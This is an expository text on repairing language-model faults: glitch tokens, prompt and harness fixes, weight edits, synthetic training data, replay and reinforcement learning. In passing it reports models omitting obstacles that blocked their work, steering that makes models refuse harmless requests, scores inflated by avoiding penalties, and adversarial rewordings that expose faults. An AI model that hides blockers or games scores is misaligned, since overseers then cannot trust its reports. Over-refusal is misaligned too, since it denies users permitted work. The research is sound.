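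Language models have often miscounted the letters in a word, even one they use correctly, because of how they receive text. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the model receives a number for each one. If a whole word is one token, the model receives a single number instead of the letters, and can learn the spelling only indirectly, from other text. Training the model on more documents that use the word correctly would not necessarily help it count the letters.

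To measure how common such faults are, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of its tokens, which the paper calls "glitch tokens". On 15% to 29% of these, the model failed only at counting. On the rest, it failed at spelling or even plain repetition, which can matter in ordinary use. When a user asked about "fortawesome", a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When the question had a space after "fort", the model correctly described a library of icons.

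Most tokenizers start with small pieces of text and join neighbouring pieces according to a list of merge rules. One repair is to delete the rule that creates a faulty token, so that the model receives smaller pieces it can handle. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, it repaired about 8,100 of the 22,026 faulty tokens but broke about 10,300 that had worked before. The tokenizer also uses faulty tokens as steps towards longer, normal ones. On another model, deleting the rule for "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

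After the tokenizer has run, GlitchPatch replaces only the faulty tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the merge rules. To find each replacement, it tests the most promising candidates on a set of prompts and keeps the best one only if it also passes a fresh set. On average, this repaired 85.1% of the faulty tokens. Normal tokens did not get worse because the method never changes them.

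Splitting every faulty token into single characters worked much less well. It repaired 48% to 54% of them on three models, and only about a third when the researchers limited the number of extra tokens. A model can therefore still mishandle letters when it receives them one by one.

Each replacement list works for only one version of a model, so the team has to build a new list after any further training. Building one took between 20 minutes and just over two hours on eight graphics processors.

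### Repairs outside the model

Replacing tokens is one of several repairs that require no training. A simpler one is to change the model's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

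A team can write and test new instructions quickly, and remove them if they cause trouble. But the repair works only where the instructions are present, so a developer who builds another product on the same model with different instructions may see the same fault again. Instructions also can't give the model a skill it lacks.

Changing the harness can also fix a format fault. The K2 Team had to train K2-Horizon to use Terminal-Bench's reply format because Terminal-Bench is an outside test. A company that owns both the model and the harness could instead make the harness accept more formats.

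If the model lacks facts, a team can add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. This suits facts that change often, since the team can update a document without changing the model. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage, and it does little for a model that already has the facts but fails to use them. Before building this, a team can test the idea by pasting the right passage into the prompt by hand. If the answers are still wrong, missing facts were not the only problem.

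For exact operations such as counting letters, the team can give the model a short program to use. The model still has to recognise when to use the program and pass it the right text, which it may fail to do if the text contains faulty tokens. Tang and colleagues sampled such tokens from five models and asked the models to copy text that contained them. Only 39.5% of the copies were correct, so a counting program would often have counted the letters of the wrong word. With GlitchPatch, 65.7% of the copies were correct.

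### Editing weights or activity directly

A team with full access to a model can also change it directly, without an ordinary training run. Some methods edit a few of the model's parameters. Others leave the parameters unchanged and alter the model's activity, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, present a method of editing weights called STAR, which they tested on models that write code. A failure in their sense is a point where the model's most likely next token differs from the correct one. The method works in three steps:

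1. It looks for neurons, here small groups of weights, that were highly active during the failure and whose adjustment would do most to correct it.
2. It calculates a change that would move the model's output from the wrong token towards the right one.
3. It uses that calculation to guide the update, which can be limited to one or two neurons.

On average, STAR fixed failures about 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier method. But using it requires knowing the correct token, which is easier for a line of code than for a long answer with many acceptable wordings. Gu and colleagues also warn that changing any weight inevitably affects the model's existing abilities and any earlier repairs.

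The IRepair method looks for the parts of a model most responsible for an error and concentrates further training on them. In an experiment on reducing toxic output, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that it repaired errors 43.6% more effectively than the closest competing method and disrupted general performance 46% less (*Can you fix a large language model without breaking everything else it does?*). They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are old and small, so the figures may not hold for current models.

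Direct edits to the model fixed fewer glitch tokens than an outside repair did. Tang and colleagues found that altering the model's internal activity fixed 24.6% of the tokens and editing their stored numbers fixed 58.4%, while attaching a small trained module, GlitchPatch, fixed 70.7%. GlitchPatch had an advantage because a team can list every faulty token in advance and apply the repair only to exact matches.

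Nobody can list every harmful request, because people can word the same request in endless ways. A repair has to cover wordings that nobody has tried, and it may then make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect using 400 cases in which open models had given harmful help they should have refused. It tested four methods of altering a model's activity, on four models. For each case, a language model wrote 29 related requests. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose but changed the wording, language, spelling or punctuation. The other ten were harmless but shared either the structure or the key words of the original.

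One of the methods, CAST, is meant to intervene only when the model's activity suggests a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 31.2% to 81.5%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by just 0.07 points. But the share of related but harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26.3 points, from 97.1% to 70.8%. A team that checked only the refusal rate and MMLU would have missed this drop. On Gemma 3 4B, the same method lowered the MMLU score by 0.52 points and the share of harmless requests answered by 22.0 points.

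Another method, AlphaSteer, showed the opposite pattern. With it, Gemma lost only 4.0 points on the harmless requests but 10.2 points on MMLU. A team that edits a model's activity therefore needs to test the model on inputs close to the repair as well as on general ability. Canesse and colleagues deliberately chose harmless requests that were similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrong refusals than these figures suggest. People whose work involves such subjects, such as security engineers, would see more.

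### Choosing between them

The repairs differ in how quickly a team can apply them, which faults they can reach and what they put at risk.

| Repair | Speed | Faults it can reach | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or a changed harness | Fastest, and easy to undo | Format faults, and behaviour the model can already produce | The fault remains wherever the change is absent |
| Retrieval | Fast once the search system exists | Missing or changing facts | Wrong passages, longer prompts |
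| A tool | Fast for a simple tool | Exact operations such as counting | The model does not use it, or gives it the wrong input |
| A direct edit to weights or activity | Often hours, but needs access to the model | One narrow failure and its close variants | Damage to similar inputs or to general ability |
| More training data | Slow | Missing knowledge, and behaviour that somebody can demonstrate | Regressions anywhere in the model |
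| Micro-tasks | Slow | Skills whose results a verifier can score | Regressions, and shortcuts that satisfy the verifier |

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. Before training anything, a team can recalculate the score, read some of the failed answers, compare their format with the one the test requires, and inspect a sample of the training labels. If the fault is in the test, the model doesn't need repair.

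A team can also combine quick and slow repairs, using new instructions to limit the harm from a fault while it prepares data for the next training run. The team should then test the retrained model without those instructions, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the training worked or the instructions are still hiding the fault. Temporary repairs left in place also add maintenance work, since each new version of the model may need different instructions or a new list of token replacements.

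Training is worthwhile when a fault affects many products, when no outside aid can supply the missing skill, or when the model has to work without such aids. The choice between more data and micro-tasks depends largely on what the model can already do. If it lacks the facts or never produces an acceptable answer, it needs more data. If it sometimes succeeds and a verifier can recognise the successes, reinforcement learning on micro-tasks can make it succeed more often.

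## Repairing a blind spot with more data

Suppose the checks show that the company's assistant never learned the rules on sending customer files to outside suppliers. The team now needs examples that teach those rules, and the work usually goes in this order:

1. Write a specification of the missing examples.
2. Collect existing examples that fit it, or generate new ones.
3. Check the examples and discard the bad ones.
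4. Mix the rest with older training material, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
5. Train the model and test it on questions kept out of training.
6. Add examples until the gains no longer justify the cost.

A specification describes the situations the examples should cover and the content and format of a correct answer. It should also include similar cases that need a different answer. For example, if every supplier example ended in a refusal, the model could do well in training by refusing every question that mentioned a supplier.

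### Aiming the data at measured weaknesses

When a language model generates the examples, the specification becomes its prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's list of weak skills makes a good specification. For each new training question, they picked a weak skill at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description and five benchmark questions that test it. They told the model to write a new question with a single answer, without paraphrasing any of the five. GPT-4o mini then answered the new question in a separate request.

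Each training set had only 128 examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Both results are averages over five training runs, on test questions that were not used to find the weaknesses.

For comparison, the researchers generated another 128 examples from a general description of what the benchmark covers. On MATH, this generic data added about 1.5 points, and the targeted data added 2.5 times as much. The targeted data also did slightly better than 128 questions taken from the part of the benchmark used to find the weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because those questions resemble the test more closely than newly collected data normally would.

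The experiment supports targeting when a team can get only a few examples, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would last with thousands. On MATH, the scores from targeted and generic data differed by about 22 of the 1,000 test questions. The result also depended on how the software grouped the questions. With another grouping method, the DS-1000 score reached only 33.4%. GPT-4o mini makes many mistakes on MATH, so some of the training answers were probably wrong.

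### Building data from discovered failures

A team can also turn the failures it has found into training examples. *Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-to-SQL, the task of translating an everyday question into a database query. Its system, SAGE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly. A language model predicts what might cause errors in the first model, then rewords the question or the descriptions of the database's columns without changing the right answer. SAGE records the patterns that caused errors and uses them to design later attempts.

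The researchers ran SAGE against Gemma 3 12B, using 1,000 training questions from the BIRD benchmark. They used the resulting 1,580 examples to fine-tune a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SAGE's altered questions | 4.37% | 9.58% |
| Accuracy on ordinary BIRD questions | 42.63% | 52.87% |
| Attempts SAGE needed to find each fault | 3.61 | 4.59 |

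The model still failed on more than 90% of the altered questions, so most of the blind spot remained. It improved more on ordinary questions, but the researchers report no comparison run trained on 1,580 ordinary BIRD examples. Some of that ten-point gain may have come from practice with BIRD's style of question.

The faults carried over between models. With patterns learned from OmniSQL, a model built for this task, SAGE outperformed a fixed list written by experts by 13.74 percentage points at exposing Gemma's faults. A single round of attacks using patterns learned from Gemma cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.38% to 22.36%. A team could therefore search a cheap open model for faults and try the same patterns on an expensive one, but it should confirm that the second model shares a fault before paying to repair it.

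A good model makes few mistakes in its own field, and if a team trains it repeatedly on those few examples, it may memorise them instead of learning the general rule (overfitting). *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added an equal number of similar examples from existing datasets, then used preference training, which paired each correct answer with the model's own answer to the same question. Llama 2 7B's mathematics score rose from 34.1 to 39.2, and its average on general tests rose from 59.1 to 59.4. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate correct answers to the questions it had failed and similar ones, its mathematics score fell to 32.6. On Mistral 7B, imitation raised the score from 58.2 to 58.9, and preference training raised it to 61.8. At least in these tests, both models scored higher when training also pushed them away from their own mistakes.

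Other methods use the model's errors to decide which examples to keep or extend. *LegalDrill* (2026) starts with pairs of sound and flawed legal arguments and keeps those in which the model is more confident in the flawed one. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) tested generating new examples from questions the model got wrong, and this worked well on all but one dataset.

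### Checking generated examples

A model that writes training examples, known as a teacher, can pass on its own errors, so the choice of teacher matters a lot. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training a model to write proofs about software in the programming language Rust. Given 100 attempts at each test problem, the trained model solved 39% of them when its examples came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% when they came from o4-mini, a weaker teacher.

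A verifier can remove some of the teacher's errors. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But a model often writes the tests too, and they can be wrong or incomplete. The training data can then be only as good and as varied as the verifier allows, a limit that *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) calls a "verification ceiling".

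They measured its effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 70,000 generated programs that had passed different checks, mixed with other data. When the test writer had to aim at unusual inputs and untested parts of the program, the model scored 3 points higher than with simple tests. Requiring each program to pass two tests instead of one also added 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered the score again.

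The stricter filters had removed too many of the hard problems. Suppose, for example, that a test wrongly rejects 5% of correct programs on easy problems and 20% on hard ones. After one test, 95% of the correct easy programs and 80% of the correct hard ones would remain. After four tests, 81% and 41% would remain. Hard problems were worth keeping. In another of the experiments, training sets with more hard problems led to scores 6 points higher on average than sets with more easy ones, even though a program had to pass only 60% of its tests.

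Checking programs for correctness still helped. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed, training on correct programs gave scores 3 points higher than training on incorrect ones. Accepting programs that passed 70% of their tests improved results when the tests were thorough but worsened them when the tests were simple. A team should therefore read some of the examples its verifier rejects as well as some it accepts.

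Checking whether two sentences mean the same thing is harder. SAGE's verifier judged whether a reworded question still had the same answer, and it agreed with human judges 89.3% of the time on 100 cases. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review 2,000 examples that the verifier had accepted, and it disagreed with the verifier on about 7% of them. If GPT-5.1 was right and the training set had the same error rate, about 108 of the set's 1,580 examples had a wrong answer.

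### Examples that are too alike

A model can learn the wrong pattern even from generated examples that are all correct. If 1,000 questions about suppliers use the same wording, the model may learn to connect that wording with the answer and fail when an employee words the question differently.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, offer a way to detect this before training. They convert each generated example and each example in a trusted reference set into an embedding, then calculate two scores:

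fidelity = exp(−n/κ)

diversity = exp(−(t − n)/κ)

Here n is the average distance from a generated example to the nearest reference example, and t is the smallest average distance the generated examples would have to move to match the whole reference set in the right proportions. Dividing by κ, the average distance between two randomly chosen reference examples, puts the scores on a common scale. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

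Suppose half the reference questions are about fractions and half are about percentages. The distance between two questions is 0 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. If all the generated questions are about fractions, each is at distance 0 from a reference question, so n is 0 and fidelity is 1. But half of them would have to move a distance of 1 to cover percentages, so t is 0.5. Since κ is also 0.5, diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

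The researchers generated several versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that differed in diversity. The versions had similar fidelity, but models trained on the less diverse ones were less accurate. A team may have no good reference set for a newly found blind spot. Logged user questions could serve as one if there are enough of them.

Fine-tuning on text from several models instead of one may also help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports signs that this narrows a model's output less.

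A team can test the model on examples from a different source to find out whether it learned more than superficial features of its training examples. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test on CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions. Words visible in a picture can mislead CLIP about what the picture shows. After CLIP was trained on artificial examples of such pictures, its accuracy on real ones rose by 41 percentage points.

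### Forgetting and replay

Further training can make a model lose some of its earlier abilities, which is known as forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with a remainder. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

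The most common defence is replay, which mixes older material into the new training data. In the version Marek and colleagues use, training reduces a combined error:

total error = error on new data + λ × error on replayed data

A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly. The tiny model had no stored examples to replay, so before each new task the researchers had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these into the training data prevented any forgetting.

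When a model's original training data are secret, the model itself can generate replay data, which is text used to help it keep old skills while it learns new ones. Marek and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They gave the original model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then penalised any change in the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token in those passages. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on general tests. Training the model in the ordinary way on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text as well.

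When the original data are public, a team can mix them with new replay examples generated by the unmodified model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built this way on the open Nemotron 3 Super, using some of Nemotron's original post-training data. Its developers could steer the generated examples towards abilities they wanted to keep, such as following instructions.

Replay data should cover many subjects. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with invented biographies. Keeping one biography of every person prevented more forgetting than keeping two biographies of half the people, although the total amount of replay data was about the same.

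Replay can also improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that without replay, their small models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do as well. For models with 8 billion parameters, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. However, replay makes training longer. If a fraction ρ of the training steps goes to old material, the run needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so 20% replay makes it 1.25 times as long and 50% doubles its length. The best fraction varied by subject, so a team has to try several.

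Replay does not prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far more than usual for its size. Even with replay, the model could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining could learn Spanish without this loss. Small models with very long pretraining may therefore be the hardest to repair with data.

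### Smaller updates and averaged weights

Another defence against forgetting is a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less but requires proportionally more steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate without much forgetting.

A popular method called LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Zeng and colleagues used it for their 128 examples, and the text-to-SQL researchers for their 1,580. Training with LoRA takes less computation and memory, and a team can remove the additional parameters to get the original model back. But a small update doesn't guarantee that the model will forget little. When Marek and colleagues trained a general model on mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

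A team can also average the model's parameters, or weights, from before and after the repair. Ilharco and colleagues use this formula for every weight:

patched weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it, an α of 0.4 gives 0.24. Without further training, the team tries several values of α, tests each resulting model on both the repaired task and older tasks, and keeps the best.

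The method raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks that CLIP had done badly. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell by less than one point. A single model repaired on all nine tasks at once came within half a point of the accuracy achieved by using a separate specialised model for each task. These are 2022 results for image classifiers, so a team working on a current language model would need to test the method again.

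Repairing tasks one after another is riskier, because a little forgetting each time can add up. Ilharco and colleagues measured the effect by averaging accuracy on repaired and older tasks. For a smaller version of CLIP, successive rounds of ordinary fine-tuning lowered this average by 4.6 points compared with the original model, while averaging the weights after each round raised it by 11 points.

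### Refreshing the data between runs

Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab avoid this build-up by starting again, as *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes. Their model, Qwen-CUA, operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. After each run, they look for tasks in the supervised training data that the model still fails, and for kinds of software it handles poorly. Updated teacher models produce new demonstrations of the failed tasks. The developers also collect more data for the weak areas and add recordings of people at work, including in specialised programs such as the 3D design tool Blender.

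After filtering out poor examples, the team trains a new model on the new mixture, always starting from the same mid-training checkpoint. Improvements pass from one version to the next through the data, and side effects of earlier fine-tuning do not build up in the weights. But the team has to repeat all of supervised fine-tuning each time, and may lose earlier repairs if it doesn't keep their data in the mixture.

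The finished model scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 73.3 for the general-purpose Qwen3.7. The developers also plot scores across successive versions, but warn that the trend is not a controlled result because they changed the teachers, the examples, the range of software and the reinforcement learning tasks between runs. We therefore can't tell from the plot how much the refreshed demonstrations contributed.

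### Deciding when to stop

More training on the same examples eventually does harm. Kotha and Liang found that error on held-out examples began to rise after too many passes through the new data. Qwen-CUA's score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 over the first 800 updates of its final round of reinforcement learning, then slipped to 0.762 by update 1,000. The developers kept the checkpoint from update 800. The highest of many scores tends to overstate the model's ability, so a team that chooses a checkpoint this way needs a separate test for the final result.

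A team can decide whether to make more examples by training on increasing portions of the data it has and comparing the scores. Suppose 250 examples raise the score on a 400-question test by 5 percentage points, 500 raise it by 7, and 1,000 raise it by 8. The last 500 examples added one point, or four questions, which could easily be chance. If many failures remain, the team should check their cause again before ordering another thousand examples, because the cause may have changed during training.

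## Repairing a blind spot with small training tasks

Suppose the company's assistant can now quote the rules on outside suppliers but decides only about one in four real cases correctly. More documents would probably add little. The team can instead train the model on micro-tasks with reinforcement learning (RL).

A micro-task consists of a prompt, an environment, a verifier and a score. Here the prompt could be an employee's request to send a file to a supplier. The environment is whatever the model can look at or change while it works, such as a searchable register of suppliers. The verifier could be a program that checks the model's decision and the rule it cites against an answer key. The score is 1 if both match and 0 otherwise.

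Some tasks need a more elaborate setup. *K2-Horizon* describes tool-use tasks in which the model works on a copy of a real database. In some of these tasks, a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the database ended in the right state, and a language model grades whatever else the task requires.

### One update by hand

The K2 Team used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL method that compares a model's attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

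advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries one supplier task four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.43. The advantage is +1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each failure.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The adjustment applies only to tokens the model wrote, not to text returned by a tool. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in the successful attempt also becomes more likely. Over many tasks these effects tend to cancel out, because pointless searches occur in failures too.

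If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73. The rarer result gets more weight per attempt, so one false score can do a lot of harm. If a server crashes during a good attempt and the software records a zero, training pushes the model away from good work. The K2 Team dropped the whole group whenever this happened. Dropping only the crashed attempt would have skewed the comparison, because crashes are more common in long attempts that use many tools.

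### Tasks of middling difficulty

When all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the comparison teaches the model nothing. The K2 Team discarded such groups. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the chance that G attempts include at least one success and one failure is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With four attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 87.5% for a task the model solves half the time, and 4% for a task it solves 1% of the time. With 128 attempts, the number the K2 Team used for each tool-use task, the chance for the harder task rises to 72%. But 128 attempts at a long task take a lot of computing time, so choosing better tasks is usually more efficient.

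The K2 Team had the model try each candidate reasoning task eight times. The team dropped the tasks that the model got right seven or eight times, removed faulty questions, and trained on the 7,500 hardest remaining tasks.

A list of training tasks chosen at the start goes out of date as the model improves. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep it current. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents, and returned most often to tasks whose latest attempts had produced large advantages. They counted a task's advantage as zero if every attempt scored the same.

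When the model never solves a task, RL has no successful attempts to reinforce. Partial credit can help, because an attempt that follows three of five rules then scores higher than one that follows only one. Another option is to give the model a hint. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes adding a little guidance from a teacher model on selected tasks so that some attempts succeed.

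### Writing tasks from the model's own failures

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate mathematics problems that target a model's weaknesses. They first train the model briefly by RL on existing problems and record its success rate on each one at every pass. A problem counts as a weakness if its success rate never reaches 50% and tends to fall. A language model then lists the concepts behind these problems, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space", and writes new problems that combine concepts from the same topic. Topics with higher failure rates get more new problems.

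The new problems have no answer key, so a separate reasoning model answers each one several times. The researchers keep a problem only if at least half of the answers agree. The model in training then tries the remaining problems, and the researchers keep those where its success rate falls within a chosen range, such as 25% to 75%.

This last filter also removes some broken problems. In one, D was the midpoint of side BC of a triangle, yet BD was 3 longer than DC. No such triangle exists, but the problem had a reference answer of 15/2. The model in training never produced that answer, so its success rate on the problem was zero.

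Liang and colleagues generated 40,000 problems for each model and compared training on them with the same amount of further training on the original problems. Average scores across eight tests rose from 46.7% to 56.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Those averages include two 30-question contests, for which the researchers counted a single attempt at each question. In one contest, the larger model gained 33.3 points on single attempts but only 7.2 when the researchers averaged 32 attempts. If we use the 32-attempt figures for both contests, the average gain falls to 8.3 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger one.

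The training reduced the original weaknesses unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 20% more of the intermediate algebra problems it had consistently failed, but only 5% more of those in geometry. New problems that the model already solved five to seven times out of eight improved it quickly but soon stopped helping, while harder ones, which it solved one to four times, improved it more slowly but for longer.

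### Scoring "I don't know"

A team also has to decide how much each kind of mistake should cost. The K2 Team wanted its model to abstain, that is, to say that it didn't know, instead of inventing facts. It trained the model on factual questions, half of which had no reliable answer, such as requests for a current statistic with no date. The scores were:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining |
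|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that a question is answerable, as far as the model can tell, and c the chance that the model's answer would be right if it is. Answering earns qc on average. Abstaining earns 0.25q + (1 − q). Answering therefore pays only when:

c > 1/q − 0.75

If the model assigns probability q = 1 to a question being answerable, it should answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. At q = 0.8, it needs more than a 50% chance. At q = 0.5, it would need more than 125%, so it should never answer.

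Half of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that couldn't tell which ones would do best by abstaining every time. It would score 0.625 per question on average, whereas a model that answered everything, and got every answerable question right, would score only 0.5. The mix of questions therefore matters as much as the scores in the table. Because the average score could rise while the model became useless, a team should track correct answers and abstentions separately.

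The 25% threshold may also be too low for some products. It comes from the model's reward of 0.25 for abstaining on an answerable question. With a reward of 0.9, the model would need more than 90% confidence to answer, even if the question were certain to have an answer.

K2-Horizon kept answering questions, and its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, stayed close to 24% throughout. Its score for avoiding invented answers rose from 15.1 before this training to 20.8 after it. The released model scored 74.7, so most of the improvement came from later stages.

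### What the experts learned

The team made five experts by training copies of K2-Horizon's largest model separately with RL. One expert's training included factual questions. The knowledge-work expert practised producing finished files from supplied documents and tables on 5,600 tasks, and its average score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%.

Training optimised a slightly different score, which also penalised malformed, invented and repeated tool calls. That score rose more, from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of the rise came from avoiding the penalties. The share of attempts with an invalid tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, almost entirely within the first 30 training steps. A team that looked only at the optimised score would have thought the model had improved at the work about twice as much as it had.

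The search expert's score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this average leaves out attempts that ran out of space before finishing. The share of these attempts grew from 14.3% to 22.4% during training. If they count as zeros, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%. The expert also improved from 59.2% to 62.5% on BrowseComp, an outside test of web research, so the training probably helped a little.

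### Sharpening an ability or adding one

RL can only reinforce attempts that the model makes. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes rare successes more common. They can investigate this by comparing how often the model succeeds on one try, called pass@1, with how often it succeeds at least once in many tries.

For the knowledge-work expert, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and success within 32 tries rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. The gap between the two shrank from 17.4 points to 8.8. Most of the gain was therefore sharpening, meaning the model became more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. These figures come from the training tasks, which may have differed between the start and the end.

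The share of tasks on which all 32 tries failed also fell, from 9.3% to 1.9%. This may not mean the model gained new abilities. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 20%, it will almost always succeed at least once in 32 tries. The task will then seem newly solvable, although the model could sometimes solve it before training.

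*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts RL as expanding a model's abilities only if the model now solves a problem that it could not have solved before with any number of tries. Experiments can only approximate this standard, because nobody can run unlimited tries.

The evidence so far varies with the kind of task. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models trained by RL did better than other models when each had one try, but worse when each had many. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about RL experiments on one or a few graphics processors, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

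Results have been more encouraging on tasks that take many steps. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent for finding information that, after three rounds of RL, did better in two tries than the original model did in sixteen. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained by RL stayed ahead of the originals however many tries both had.

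The trained model improved mostly because it recovered better from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained versions of a small model in the same situations and compared their next steps. On a coding task, the trained version took the better step in only 46.8% of situations. After the researchers inserted an error, it took the better step in 67.3% and finished the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the original.

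When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps, the trained models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. A team whose product makes bank transfers or deletes records should therefore test single steps too, because the model may have no chance to correct a mistake.

Sharpening is enough for most repairs, since users usually give a model one try. Comparing the model's success rate on one try with its success rate over many tries can also help a team choose between more RL and more data.

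### Merging the experts

Training one model on all five domains at once would let a skill learned in one domain help in another. But rapid progress in one domain can hurt performance in the others. The K2 Team chose separate experts partly because different groups could train them on different computers with different settings.

The team then merged the experts' parameters, which took a few minutes. For many parameters, it averaged the changes from only those experts in which the parameter had changed. If a parameter rose by 0.10 in one expert and stayed the same in the other four, the merged model kept the full 0.10, while an ordinary average would have kept 0.02. The team used a second method for parameters that had changed in all the experts.

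| Test | Before RL | Expert in that domain | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (banking tasks with tools) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding invented answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

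The merged model kept most of the gains and beat the expert on four of the six measures, but it lost about a third of the expert's gain on the banking tasks. A team that merges repairs should therefore retest each one, even if the average score has gone up.

### Loops that practice did not remove

Training can also create faults. The K2 Team reports that extensive training on long tasks made its smaller models prone to endless repetition, which the team later had to repair.

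The largest model's loops came from its habit of repeatedly interrupting stalled commands. RL reduced the share of its Terminal-Bench attempts containing such a loop only slightly, from 12.9% to 11.6%. But the share of turns inside a loop that exactly repeated the previous turn's commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3%, because the model varied its commands while remaining stuck.

SFT brought the figure below 1%. The K2 Team attributes this to the training data, which included no sessions from the test's harness until SFT. Practice is unlikely to remove a habit if the practice environment never triggers it. In the SFT sessions from that harness, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed an unchanged screen. Comparable mid-training data had 446 such turns, and the agent waited in none of them.

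### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

RL may damage a model's other abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

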